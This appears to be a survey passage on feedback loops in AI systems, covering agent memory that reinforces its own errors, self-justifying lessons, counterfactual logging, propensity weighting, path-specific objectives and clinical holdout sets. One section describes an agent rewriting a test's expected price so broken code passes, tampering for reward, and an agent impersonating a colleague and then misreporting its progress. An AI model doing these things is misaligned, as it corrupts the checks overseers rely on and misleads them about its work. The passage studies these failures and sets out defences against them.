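The researchers then tried to keep the stores accurate. In one experiment, 15 of the 150 steps added a true record from outside instead of the agent's answer. The share of stores that ended mostly false was 20% when these steps came first, 33% when they were evenly spaced, 40% when they came last, and 47% when there were none. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the results ranked in the same order in a later experiment with 220 runs for each schedule.

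Arithmetic explains much of the difference. If nine of a store's ten records are false, adding 15 true records cuts the false share to 9/25, or 36%. If the agent first adds 135 false answers, the same 15 records cut it only to 144/160, or 90%. These schedules would be equivalent under a rule that specifies only what share of the data should come from outside.

A consistency filter accepted an answer only if it agreed with most of the records the agent had just read. The filter helped or did no harm when the store began mostly true, but when the store began mostly false, it blocked corrections and accepted the falsehood, much as majority-vote training rewards a popular wrong answer. In one comparison of three models, the stores ended 73%, 75% and 93% false on average without the filter, and more than 99% false for all three models with it.

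Labeling each record with its origin had mixed effects. One model's copying fell from 80% to 22%, while another's rose from 31% to 58%. Labels reliably improved the outcome only if they correlated with whether a record was true. An agent's own answers can be right or wrong, so it can't tell whether a record is true just from knowing that it wrote it. An agent that used the labels perfectly to ignore everything it had written would avoid double counting, but it would still have the original ten records, nine of them false, and would need new information to correct them.

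All these percentages depend heavily on how the agent retrieves records. The experiments used random draws, while many memory systems rank notes by their similarity to the question. In a small test, ranking reduced the proportion of stores that ended mostly false from 53% to 3% when they began 10% false, but raised it from 93% to 100% when they began 90% false. The ranking returned the same eight records at every step that the researchers checked, so the agent hardly ever saw its new answers. The ranking could not favour true records, because the question doesn't contain the digit that distinguishes true records from false ones.

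Real systems also delete or overwrite notes and follow many facts at once. The researchers make no claim about how often deployed agents get into this state. The one-in-eight threshold applies only to random draws from a store that never loses a record.

### Lessons that justify the mistake

Agents also store lessons, which are advice drawn from earlier tasks. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reflection*, describe a *self-confirmation trap*, in which an agent makes a mistake and then stores a lesson that recommends or justifies it. In their example, the rules of a task forbid paying for reservation changes with travel certificates. An agent tries to pay this way, and the system rejects the payment. The agent concludes that it took the steps in the wrong order and stores advice to reorder them and try again, even though the rejection was sound outside evidence against the payment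 method.

Zhu and colleagues had annotators examine lessons from customer-service tasks with at least one failed attempt. They found the trap in 22% of lessons when an agent reflected on a single attempt of its own, and in 11% when the same model compared four attempts. The researchers' method reduced this to 5% by dividing the work into three stages. Two different models each attempt the task twice, a third model compares the four attempts and drafts lessons, and the first two models review each draft separately. A lesson enters memory only if both approve it.

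Individually, the reviewers caught 60% and 68% of the wrong lessons. If their misses were unrelated, the pair would let through 0.40 × 0.32, or about 13%. They let through 12%, so the second reviewer added about as much as an independent one would have. They also rejected 18% of the correct lessons.

On new tasks from three service areas, an agent succeeded 76.4% of the time without memory, 76.5% with lessons from its own reflection, and 85.1% with lessons from the three-stage method. Much of the benefit doesn't require different models. On repeated retail tasks, self-reflection gave 82.9%, the three stages with one model in every role gave 86.6%, and the version with different models gave 88.6%. The reviewers reread existing records without retrying the task, so a misreading they share can still go undetected.

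To test whether bad lessons change behaviour, the researchers selected cases in which the search step had returned a trap lesson. Over 60 attempts, the agent repeated the error half the time. Removing the lesson lowered this to 30%, and correcting it lowered it to 20%. The lesson caused many of the repeated errors, but the agent also tended to make the mistake without it.

Deleting a bad rule may not end the loop. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an agent can act on a faulty rule and then derive a new rule from the result, which brings the error back in a different form. In the paper's alternative design, the agent keeps only its past actions and their outcomes, and works out fresh advice for each task. Of the designs compared, this one had the highest overall success on new tasks and used the fewest model calls on average.

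A lesson can also cause trouble when the agent did nothing wrong. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested 11 recent models on invented tasks with a choice between two tools. A log of hundreds of earlier runs showed which tool was more reliable. After that many runs, one more failure should barely change a tool's success rate. For example, a tool that has worked in 216 of 240 runs drops from 90% to 89.6%.

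Each model wrote a lesson after the better tool had failed by chance. A new session of the same model was then given the log, a report of the failure and the lesson. It chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. The lesson contained no new observations, so the model had in effect counted the same failure twice. Some of these choices may reflect a reasonable suspicion that the tool was still broken. The lesson increased choices of the worse tool by 18 percentage points when the log left that possibility open, and by 4 points when the log included a statement that failures were independent.

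Six models showed a clear effect, while five, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, showed a small one or none. The worse tool's share fell to 3.1% when models received the same instructions for writing lessons after successes as after failures, and could say that nothing needed to change.

### When an agent reads back its own change

The loop can also run through a file, a web page or a test. Suppose a shop takes 10% off orders of £100 or more. A test checks that an order of exactly £100 costs £90, but the shop's program charges £100 because it discounts only orders above £100. An agent rewrites the code that applies the discount, but the test still fails. The agent decides that the test must be out of date and changes the expected price to £100. The test now passes, and the agent reports that the program works.

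If every right program passes the original test and one wrong program in ten does too, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 10. But the agent copied the program's own output into the test as the expected price, so the program would pass whether it was right or wrong, and the ratio is 1. Reading that price back gives the agent no evidence of what the shop wants. The altered test will also reject the program if someone later corrects it.

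Running both versions of the program against both versions of the test shows where the pass came from:

| | Original test | Altered test |
|---|---|---|
| Original program | Fails | Passes |
| Rewritten program | Fails | Passes |

Altering the test changed the result, but rewriting the program did not. An agent can make this comparison only if it has logged its changes and kept the earlier files, so it should do both before editing anything it will later read as evidence. If the log shows that the agent changed a test, a pass on that test needs separate support, but passes on tests it didn't change still count.

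The agent may have been right about the test. If the shop had limited the discount to orders above £100, the new expected price would be correct, but the evidence for it would be the shop's announcement, not the passing test. An agent that writes both a program and its tests can also get a pass that isn't evidence of correctness without altering anything, if it misread the shop's rule before writing either.

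This is an honest error, because the agent believes that the test was wrong. An agent that alters a test to get credit for a program it knows is broken is tampering. It hasn't misjudged the evidence, but people who accept the pass have, and a training process that rewards the pass treats it as evidence that the program works. An honest agent needs only an accurate log to discount the pass. A tampering agent may leave its change out of the log, so developers need a log that the surrounding software writes automatically and a test that the agent can't edit. Even then, an agent that can read the test may write a program that handles only the cases in it.

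Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a real case in which an agent altered its surroundings while working in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The researchers attribute the agent's belief that it had asked Turner mainly to the misdirected message rather than the new name. But the agent never restored the old name, and anyone who later looked up Turner in the chat system could have found the agent's account. Comparing the list of users before and after would have revealed the change at once.

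### Contradicting evidence that agents ignored

Logs and comparisons help only if the agent acts on what they show. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on question-answering tasks. In 68 of them, the record contradicted the agents' mistaken belief or action before the run failed, but the agents acted on this evidence in only seven. In 41 runs the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to check a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

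The errors typically began early, about a fifth of the way through the run. In 34 runs the agents responded to signs of trouble, usually by making a new plan or trying again, but they never fully removed the error. They often changed the next action but kept the belief that had led to the problem. Returning an agent to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it.

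The study included only failures, so seven out of 68 isn't the rate at which agents use contradicting evidence in general. Agents that noticed a contradiction in time may have succeeded and been left out of the sample. A language model did the annotation, and the researchers had not yet compared its judgements with people's. The errors included wrong decisions and invented facts as well as loops through memory. The study is still a good reason not to assume that an agent will correct itself just because the right information is in its input.

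### Tracing a note back to its source

The factory agent could have avoided its mistake by counting sources instead of documents. Its note, plan and summary all lead back to one email, so together they count as one source. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance in agents, separates what influenced a decision from what supports it. The note influenced the plan, but only the email supports the delivery time. A record of influence alone would show how the documents are connected, but not that they all rest on a single ambiguous message.

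Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, audit agents' notes by checking each one against the conversations that came before it. They don't count earlier notes as independent evidence for claims from the same conversations. In one of their examples, a user mentions a new job and a move to Boston, and the agent notes that the user moved because of the job. The user did mention both facts, but there may be no evidence that the job caused the move.

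Their results also show that this kind of checking is difficult. Notes often cite only part of their evidence. Of the notes whose citations were insufficient, about 60% had enough support elsewhere in the earlier conversations, so a strict rule against poorly cited notes would discard many sound ones. Giving language models more of the history helped them keep those notes, but they still accepted 59% to 89% of the unsupported ones, depending on the model.

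The problem grows when several agents share a memory, because five agents may repeat one outdated note. Qi, Xu and Li (2026), in *When Not to Write Memory*, tested rules for deciding which claims to store on 120 human-labelled claims. One rule counted distinct sources and checked where each claim applied, but 37% of the claims it accepted should not have been stored. Grouping reports that shared a source, prompt or tool cut that share to 3%, but this stricter rule automatically stored only 45% of the good claims and sent 69% of all claims to people for review. A simpler rule, which sent every claim without independent sources to review, had nearly the same error rate, stored 88% of the good claims and sent 49% of all claims to review.

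Neither rule is ready to run unsupervised. In a harder test, reviewers found none of 133 claims from other coding agents safe to store automatically. They rejected all 11 that had passed the researchers' own checks.

Another approach is to let the agent look up where a lesson came from. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) link each lesson to the full record of the attempt behind it, stored in files that the agent can read but not change. The record includes how the surroundings responded, which a short lesson may leave out or misstate. In a household simulation, for instance, another memory system had stored a rule that a task was finished once an object lay beside a lit lamp, even though the attempt behind that rule contradicted it.

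Agents with these links scored 90.2 on average across eight sets of tasks, compared with 87.0 for agents that had the same lessons without the links. On tasks that the agent usually solved without memory, failures fell from 6.5% to 4.5%. Many such failures are due to chance, since repeat runs without any memory failed 9.7% of the time. Having the links also didn't guarantee that agents would use them. In the three simulated worlds where Lee and colleagues counted, agents opened the records in only 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones.

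Rereading the original record can correct a bad summary, but it can't add evidence the record doesn't contain. The factory agent could reread the ambiguous email many times and still be 60% sure. It needs a source that it can't write to, such as the supplier's own delivery records. It could also ask the supplier how long delivery takes, so that the supplier has to provide the figure. If it instead writes "we understand that delivery takes five days", a busy supplier may agree without checking, and the reply would then partly repeat the agent's guess.

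## Recording and randomising outputs to identify what they caused

When the factory agent's message suggests a delivery time and the supplier agrees, an ordinary log can't show how the supplier would have answered a neutral question, because it contains only the message sent and the reply received. But if a system sends many messages, it can vary them at random and record how it chose each one. Developers can then estimate what difference the wording made.

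### Why an ordinary log is not enough

Suppose a bank forecasts a 20% risk of default for every high-income borrower and 60% for every low-income borrower, and sets interest rates accordingly. The default rates then match the forecasts exactly. The forecasts may have had no effect, or the underlying rates may have been 14% and 42%, with each percentage point of forecast risk adding 0.3 points to the default rate (14 + 0.3 × 20 = 20 and 42 + 0.3 × 60 = 60).

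Everyone with the same income gets the same forecast, so both explanations fit the bank's records perfectly, however many borrowers it observes. But if the bank lowered its forecast for low-income borrowers to 40%, the first explanation implies that 60% of them would still default, while the second implies that 54% would.

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves that if a prediction is a fixed function of the input and affects the outcome, no amount of data on inputs, predictions and outcomes can separate the prediction's effect from the input's without further assumptions. A performatively stable model, which retraining no longer changes, can keep producing such data indefinitely.

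Many datasets don't include the predictions. A model trained on such data builds in the influence of the old forecasts, so it becomes inaccurate when the forecasts change. In the second version of the bank example, lowering a forecast by 20 points would make the model wrong by 6 points. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore urge developers to record predictions routinely.

### Three conditions that reveal the effect

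An effect is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the kind collected would leave only one possible value for it. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe three conditions under which the effects of predictions are identifiable.

One way to identify what forecasts caused is to randomise them. Suppose a bank uses forecasts of default to set interest rates. If it adds a random amount to each forecast, borrowers with the same income get different forecasts, and any systematic difference in their defaults must come from the forecasts. If the bank never varies its forecasts by more than 5 points, though, it learns little about the effect of a 20-point change. It may also be unable to randomise them, because that would make interest rates random, which regulators restrict. Some systems already add noise to their predictions to protect privacy, and that noise works just as well for this purpose.

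The effect can also be identified without randomness if the deployed model is more complex than the direct relationship between input and outcome. Suppose debt alone would raise default risk in a straight line, while the bank's forecast follows a curve. If actual defaults show the same curve, the curve must come from the forecasts. This works only if the analyst knows that the direct relationship is simpler than the model and that the forecast's effect is additive.

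The third condition is that predictions come in separate categories. If a bank labels everyone with a credit score below 600 "high risk", borrowers with scores of 599 and 601 are nearly alike but get different labels. A jump in defaults at 600 then measures the label's effect. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Applying the result to borrowers far from the threshold also requires assuming that the label has the same effect on everyone.

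The researchers tested this on US Census records, generating the outcomes themselves so that they knew the true effect. With a fixed linear predictor and 200,000 records, giving a new model the old predictions as an extra input made it worse at predicting outcomes after the predictor changed, because it attributed the outcomes entirely to the predictions. Under each of the three conditions, the extra input helped, and the model did about as well as one trained on data from after the change. With only 5,000 records, errors grew as the new predictions moved further from the old ones, so the researchers recommend changing a deployed model in small steps.

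These tests show that the method works when its assumptions are true. Two of these assumptions are that a prediction about one person doesn't affect anyone else and that predictions don't change the inputs. A chatbot whose answers change what its users ask next would violate the second.

### Detecting influence with a little noise

Sometimes developers only need to know whether a system influences its own data. In *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013) imagine a search engine that learns people click more on news. It then features the results it classifies as news. Their position brings them more clicks, which makes them look even more like news. In a large company, where many models feed into one another, there may be no one who knows all the ways this can happen.

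Their method adds a small random amount to each of today's predictions and checks whether tomorrow's predictions move with it. Today's and tomorrow's predictions usually resemble each other anyway, so the resemblance proves nothing. But the noise can affect tomorrow's predictions only if today's published ones changed something. If β is how far tomorrow's prediction moves per unit of noise, then

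standard error of β ≈ natural spread of tomorrow's predictions / (spread of the noise × √*n*),

where *n* is the number of predictions. If the natural spread is ten times that of the noise, measuring β to within 0.01 takes a million predictions. Today's prediction usually explains much of the natural variation. If it explains 96%, allowing for it cuts the requirement to 40,000. Wager and colleagues piloted the method on a model in use at a search engine. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) adds a practical detail, which is to keep the original predictions secret from other engineering teams, so that their systems can respond only to the noisy ones.

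A developer can also run such a test before deploying any model. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, assign one of two predictions to each case at random and compare the outcomes. If *s* is the sum of the two outcome rates and *d* is the difference between them, their estimate of the number of cases needed in each group, at the usual 5% significance level, is

*N* = 3.84 × (2*s* − *s*²) / (2*d*²).

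For rates of 50% and 60%, this gives about 190 cases per group, and for 50% and 51%, about 19,200. With that many cases, the test would miss the effect about half the time, and detecting it four times out of five takes roughly twice as many cases. A negative result from a small trial is therefore weak evidence that a system's outputs have no influence. The method also compares only averages, so it can miss the effect of a prediction that helps some people and harms others equally.

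### What to record

*Counterfactual logging* means recording, with each output, what else the system could have produced and how likely each option was. The probability of the output that it actually gave is called its *propensity*. A useful log would contain the following:

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| The input and the version of the system | To know which choice the system faced |
| The output, the alternatives and their probabilities | To estimate what another way of choosing would have produced |
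| Who saw the output, when, and how it looked to them | To tell people who ignored it from people who never saw it |
| The reaction, or the lack of one | To allow for the fact that only some people react |
| Any action that someone took because of the output | To separate the effect of the words from that of the action |

The system should record the propensity when it makes the choice, because reconstructing it later is difficult. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) notes that the probabilities with which logged responses were chosen are often unknown. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) had to estimate such probabilities afterwards by training classifiers to predict the coach's choice of tool and style. It also estimated how likely each user was to leave a rating.

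### Weighting reactions by their propensity

Suppose a platform shows each visitor item A with probability 0.9 and item B with probability 0.1. Over 1,000 visits, it shows A 900 times and gets 450 likes, and shows B 100 times and gets 60. A learner that counts likes would strongly favour A. *Inverse-propensity weighting* divides each like by the probability of showing the item that earned it:

A: 450 / 0.9 = 500 likes per 1,000 showings

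B: 60 / 0.1 = 600 likes per 1,000 showings

More generally, the log can be used to estimate how well any other way of choosing outputs, called a policy, would have done:

estimated average reaction = (1/*n*) Σ *r*ᵢ × π(*i*) / *p*ᵢ

Here *r*ᵢ is the reaction to output *i*, *p*ᵢ is its recorded propensity, and π(*i*) is the probability that the new policy would have given the same output. For a policy of always showing B, π is 1 whenever the platform showed B and 0 otherwise, so the estimate is 0.6 likes per visit.

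In this example, dividing likes by showings would have given the same answer. That shortcut fails when the platform treats different people differently. Suppose half of 1,000 visitors are enthusiasts, who like most things, and the platform shows A to 90% of them but to only 10% of the casual visitors:

| | 500 enthusiasts | 500 casual visitors | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes for A per showing | 270 of 450 (60%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 280 of 500 (56%) |
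| Likes for B per showing | 35 of 50 (70%) | 135 of 450 (30%) | 170 of 500 (34%) |
| Weighted likes for A | 270 / 0.9 = 300 | 10 / 0.1 = 100 | 400 |
| Weighted likes for B | 35 / 0.1 = 350 | 135 / 0.9 = 150 | 500 |

Both groups prefer B, but A has the higher overall rate because the platform showed it mostly to enthusiasts, who are easy to please. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. The weighted figures are correct, and calculating them requires only the propensity of each showing, not a record of who was an enthusiast.

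Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, found the same reversal in data from the search engine Bing. People clicked on the second ad on a page more often when the system expected the top ad to be popular (7.5% of the time) than when it didn't (6.2%). But when the researchers split the second ads into those with high and low expected click rates, people clicked on the second ad less often in both groups when the system expected the top ad to be popular. The researchers warned that another hidden factor could reverse the conclusion again, so they preferred to randomise.

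### Rare outputs and outputs never tried

Weighting makes the estimate for B less precise, because each like counts as ten. The estimate of 600 has a standard error of about 75, compared with about 17 for A. The difference of 100 between the two items has a standard error of about 81, so this log is weak evidence that B is better. A variant called self-normalising, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of visits, cuts B's standard error to about 49.

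Another common remedy is *clipping*, which caps the weight given to any one reaction. It makes estimates steadier but biases them. With a cap of 5, B's estimate would fall from 600 to 300, and A would wrongly rank above B. The health-coaching study set its cap at 50, and at most 0.29% of its weights reached it.

Bottou and colleagues drop outputs with very large weights and then calculate how far off the result could be. This gives two margins of error, one from having too few data and the other from the system rarely trying the outputs in question. Collecting more data reduces the first but does little for the second unless the developers change what the system tries.

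If the system never showed B, weighting can't help, because it would mean dividing by a propensity of zero, and the log is consistent with any estimate of B's value. This problem is serious for language models because they can write far more answers than they will ever try. The weight for a whole answer is also the product of its tokens' ratios. If a new model makes every token of a 200-token answer 5% more likely, the answer gets a weight of about 17,000.

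Developers can avoid such weights by randomising a few broad choices, such as tone or length, and weighting only those. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) instead uses reactions to one sentence to help estimate reactions to similar ones. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that new text is cheap to generate but expensive to grade reliably. For offline tests, developers can therefore often let the new model write its own answers and spend their money on grading, but they can't generate real users' reactions in the same way.

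When a log has no recorded propensities, rough estimates of them may still be useful. Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, sort reactions into groups with similar estimated propensities instead of weighting each reaction separately, so a single bad estimate does less damage. They checked the method on two datasets that included reactions to randomly chosen items. The method's ranking of recommenders correlated more strongly than the standard test's with the ranking from the random-item reactions. The correlation was 14% higher in one dataset and 40% higher in the other.

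### A test on a live search engine

The Bing experiment shows that randomising can work at scale without much disruption. An ad needs a minimum score, called a reserve, to appear above the search results. For five weeks, the system multiplied the reserves for each page by a random number, which averaged 1 and was between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. From 22 million pages, Bottou and colleagues estimated what would have happened under many other settings. Bing also lowered the reserves by about 18% on a separate share of the traffic, and the results closely matched the estimates. The randomising slightly increased the number of ads above the results but made no significant difference to clicks or revenue.

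The calculation can also use the probability of the page instead of the probability of the exact reserve, because users see only the page, never an ad's score. If several reserves would have produced the same page, the clicks would have been the same too. Using the page's probability made the weights less extreme and allowed accurate estimates, from the same data, for settings further from the ones in use.

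The experiment couldn't measure slow change because the system randomised each page separately, so the same person could see pages with many ads and pages with few. Too many irrelevant ads can teach people to ignore all ads, but this design would not show that effect. The estimates describe what different reserves would have done if users and advertisers had not adapted. Randomising a chatbot's replies one at a time would also miss any effect that builds up over months.

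### Correcting a recommender that keeps retraining

In a recommender system, each round of recommendations depends on the ratings from earlier rounds. In *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022) weight each rating by the inverse of the probability that the system would recommend that item to that user, given its estimates of users' tastes at the time. Ratings of unlikely recommendations then count for more, so the weighted training data resemble ratings of randomly chosen items.

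The basic version requires that the system could have recommended any set of items to any users in every round. Real platforms often don't meet this requirement, for instance because they never recommend the same film twice to the same person. The method can allow for this under three other assumptions. Recommending an item to one user must not affect other ratings in the same round, each user's response to an item must stay the same over time, and the system must have had some chance of recommending each item to each user in at least one round.

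In a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, the correction reduced the average squared error in predicted ratings from 2.00 to 1.82, while the best earlier method reached 1.90. The correction also improved accuracy in two other simulations, although training on randomly chosen items usually worked better.

The correction made different users' recommendations less alike in a simulation based on MovieLens data, but more alike in one based on the work of Chaney and colleagues. In the second simulation, training on random items also made recommendations more alike, so the feedback loop can't have been the cause. None of the simulations involved real people.

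Assuming stable responses means assuming that recommendations don't change what people like. Krauth and colleagues suggest letting tastes vary with time, but tastes would then depend on the date and not on what each user had seen. The correction therefore deals with selection but not with this kind of influence.

Results from existing users also may not apply to new ones. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, show that in the worst case, the people in the sample make the predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite. They also prove a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

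### Separating persuasion from correctness

All these methods estimate how much approval an output causes, including approval gained through persuasion. If the chatbot in the earlier reviewer example chose its presentation by coin toss and recorded each choice, the developers would correctly find that persuasion raises approval from 55% to 82.5%, but they would not learn whether the extra approval went to right answers.

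To find out, the developers need to vary correctness as well. They can take questions with known answers, prepare a right and a wrong answer to each, and write both in a plain and a persuasive style. Each reviewer then sees one of the four versions, chosen at random. With the approval rates from the earlier example, the results are:

| | Plain | Persuasive | Added by persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
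| Right answer | 80% | 90% | +10 points |
| Wrong answer | 30% | 75% | +45 points |
| Added by being right | +50 points | +15 points | −35 points |

Being right adds 32.5 points on average across both styles, and persuasion adds 27.5 on average across right and wrong answers. The figure in the corner is the *interaction*, which here means persuasion shrinks the advantage of being right by 35 points. A plain wrong answer has 30% approval, so a persuasive right one has 30 + 50 + 45 − 35 = 90%.

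The interaction helps to distinguish persuasion from useful explanation. When the chatbot showed its working, reviewers approved 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Being right therefore raised approval by 85 percentage points, compared with 50 for plain answers, which gives an interaction of +35. But a positive interaction doesn't guarantee that approval has become better evidence of a right answer. If a style raised approval to 98% for right answers and 40% for wrong ones, the interaction would be +8, but the likelihood ratio of an approval would fall from 2.7 for plain answers to 2.5.

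With 100 reviews of each version, the interaction would have a standard error of about 8 points, so a value of −35 would be easy to detect. Reliably detecting a value of −5 would take about 2,000 reviews of each version. The two styles must also make the same claims. If the persuasive version adds an invented statistic, the experiment measures the effect of the statistic as well as the effect of the style.

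The design, like an audit by experts, can't be used on questions that nobody can answer. It also gives only averages. In the example, at least 45 of every 75 approvals of persuasive wrong answers would not have happened if the answers had been presented plainly, but the experiment can't show which ones.

### Predicting, telling and acting

Predictions about people can be harder to separate from their effects, because the person may learn of the prediction and someone may also act on it. In *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?* (2026), Kim proposes studying these steps separately. A system could keep a prediction secret, share it with the person without anyone acting on it, or use it to decide on help.

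Suppose a system predicts that certain people will withdraw from social life, and researchers randomly assign those people to three groups. Among those who aren't told of the prediction, 60% withdraw. Among those who are told but get no help, 70% withdraw, and among those who are told and get help, 40% withdraw. The prediction was therefore right for 60% of the people who weren't told of it. Telling people raised withdrawal by 10 percentage points, and helping those who were told lowered it by 30.

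Kim also suggests letting some people reject or postpone the system's interpretation. If they move towards it less than people without that option, part of the later agreement probably came from the system. A clinician who has already seen the prediction can't independently check it. Kim reports no trial of this proposal, and one could raise ethical problems, since hiding a prediction may mean withholding help from someone who needs it.

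If a prediction affects the outcome only through the action it leads to, a forecaster can give a separate forecast for each action, as in the earlier example of pumps with and without servicing. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) discusses the same problem for a government that imposes social distancing only when it expects many Covid-19 cases. Separate forecasts fail if people also react to the forecast itself, for example by staying at home before they are required to. Kim's second group, whose members hear the prediction but get no help, would reveal such a reaction.

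### Training on only some of the routes

An experiment can show how much of a system's reward comes from changing people. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose leaving that part out of the training objective. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say how it ought to be and easy to manipulate for gain. A person's political beliefs are an example. An ordinary agent learns to maximise

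reward(action *a*, delicate state as it develops after *a*).

With a path-specific objective, it maximises

reward(action *a*, delicate state as it would have developed after a default action).

The agent then gains nothing from changing the delicate state, because the calculation ignores the change.

In their simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person blocks the short path, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them. If the person's position is the delicate state, the calculation treats them as still standing there even after a push, so pushing is useless and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it can still respond to changes it didn't seek.

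For the reviewer, the default could be a plain presentation. Using the figures from the four-cell experiment, a right answer would earn 80 and a wrong one 30 in either style, so training would no longer favour persuasion. But it would no longer reward showing the working either, because showing the working also acts through the reviewer's beliefs. The developers have to decide which kinds of influence to exclude, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as a complicated ethical decision.

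The method also requires a diagram of what affects what, at least partial observation of the delicate state, and a sensible default. Beliefs are hard to observe, and a diagram that omits a causal path will leave the incentive in place. Beyond a single step, even a perfect experiment can't generally measure the required effect. For example, a recommended video changes a user's viewing history, which affects both later clicks and later tastes. The calculation must combine the user's clicks after watching the video with the tastes the same user would have had without watching it, but nobody can be observed in both conditions. Developers therefore have to rely on a simulation or further assumptions.

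The researchers tried three ways of filling this gap in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. They either calculated how tastes would have developed under random recommendations, assumed a simple rule for how tastes change, or treated tastes as fixed at their starting point. All three slowed the drift in users' tastes with little loss of accuracy, and the first worked slightly better than the others.

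None of them stopped the users' tastes from drifting. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even a recommender that chose at random changed their tastes, and an accurate one changed them faster because it showed the same topics more often. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it rarely do harm. They know of no general way to prove that a state is stable. A chatbot trained in this way would have no incentive to persuade its reviewers, but its answers could still persuade them, so developers would still need to measure how reliable the reviewers' approvals were.

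## Keeping some people and cases free of the system's influence

When a system changes the outcomes it learns from, its developers can keep some people outside its influence and train it on their outcomes instead. Suppose a hospital's risk score gives one group of patients a 40% chance of a serious illness. Doctors treat them, and only 15% fall ill. Retraining on these outcomes lowers the score to 15%. If doctors treat only patients who score above 20%, this group will alternate between being treated and untreated with each retraining, like the pumps in the earlier example.

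Under a more gradual treatment rule, the error can become permanent. Suppose doctors treat a share of these patients that rises in proportion to the score, from nobody at 0% to everyone at 40%. With repeated retraining, the score settles at 24.6%. Doctors then treat 62% of the group and 24.6% fall ill, so the forecast looks perfect. Treating everyone would have cut the share who fall ill to 15%.

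### A group without a score

A *holdout* here is a randomly chosen group of patients for whom the hospital computes no score. Doctors use their ordinary judgement, and if they would not have treated these patients without the score, 40% fall ill. A model trained on the holdout therefore keeps the original figure. The standard error of the estimate is √(0.4 × 0.6 / *n*) for *n* patients:

| Patients of this kind held out | Standard error | Where about 95% of estimates would fall | Extra illnesses from the missing treatment |
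|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 points | 30% to 50% | 25 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 37% to 43% | 250 |

A hundred patients are enough to rule out a risk of 15%, but too few to detect a rise in risk from 40% to 45%. A thousand would usually be enough to detect that rise. If only one patient in ten is of this kind, the hospital has to hold out about 10,000 patients to get 1,000 of them.

The hospital can't avoid this drawback by studying patients who received a score and went untreated, as Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*. Doctors had reasons for leaving those patients untreated. If they mostly chose not to treat people who looked robust, the untreated group's outcomes would understate the risk.

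### How large the holdout should be

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues compare three policies: keeping the old model forever, retraining it on patients who received scores, and retraining it on a holdout. They assume that the true risk keeps changing gradually and that patients arrive independently at a steady rate. They also assume that a model's average squared error falls in proportion to the number of patients it was trained on, and that the harm from an inaccurate score is proportional to this error.

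A larger holdout gives everyone else a better score but leaves more people without one. In simplified form, with *n* people held out of a population of *N*,

total cost ≈ *an* + *bN*/*n*,

where *a* is the cost to each person held out and *b*/*n* is the average cost to everyone else of errors in the score. The cost is lowest when *n* = √(*bN*/*a*), so a population 100 times as large needs a holdout only ten times as large. If 500 is the best number for 10,000 patients (5%), then 5,000 is best for a million (0.5%).

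The other two policies do worse in the long run because their errors don't shrink as the population grows. An old model becomes less accurate as the true risk changes, however many patients the hospital sees. In a model retrained on treated patients, the effect of treatment appears as low risk, and more data make that wrong estimate more precise. Under both policies, the total loss grows at least in proportion to the population.

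With a holdout, some loss still comes from changes in risk between updates. At a fixed update interval, that part also grows in proportion to the population, but even an ideal method that could observe untreated risk without withholding anything would incur it. If updates are also more frequent for larger populations, the total loss can grow as slowly as *N*^(2/3), so a population a thousand times as large would have about a hundred times the loss.

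The researchers applied the method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help to prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they estimated that the best holdout was about 10,300, or 2.6%, with 8,172 expected cases. A more flexible calculation gave a holdout of 13,300 with 8,164 expected cases, so the exact size makes little difference near the best value. They advise erring towards a larger holdout, because harm can rise steeply when the model has too little data. The original patient data were not public, so they used synthetic records to estimate how the score improves with more data.

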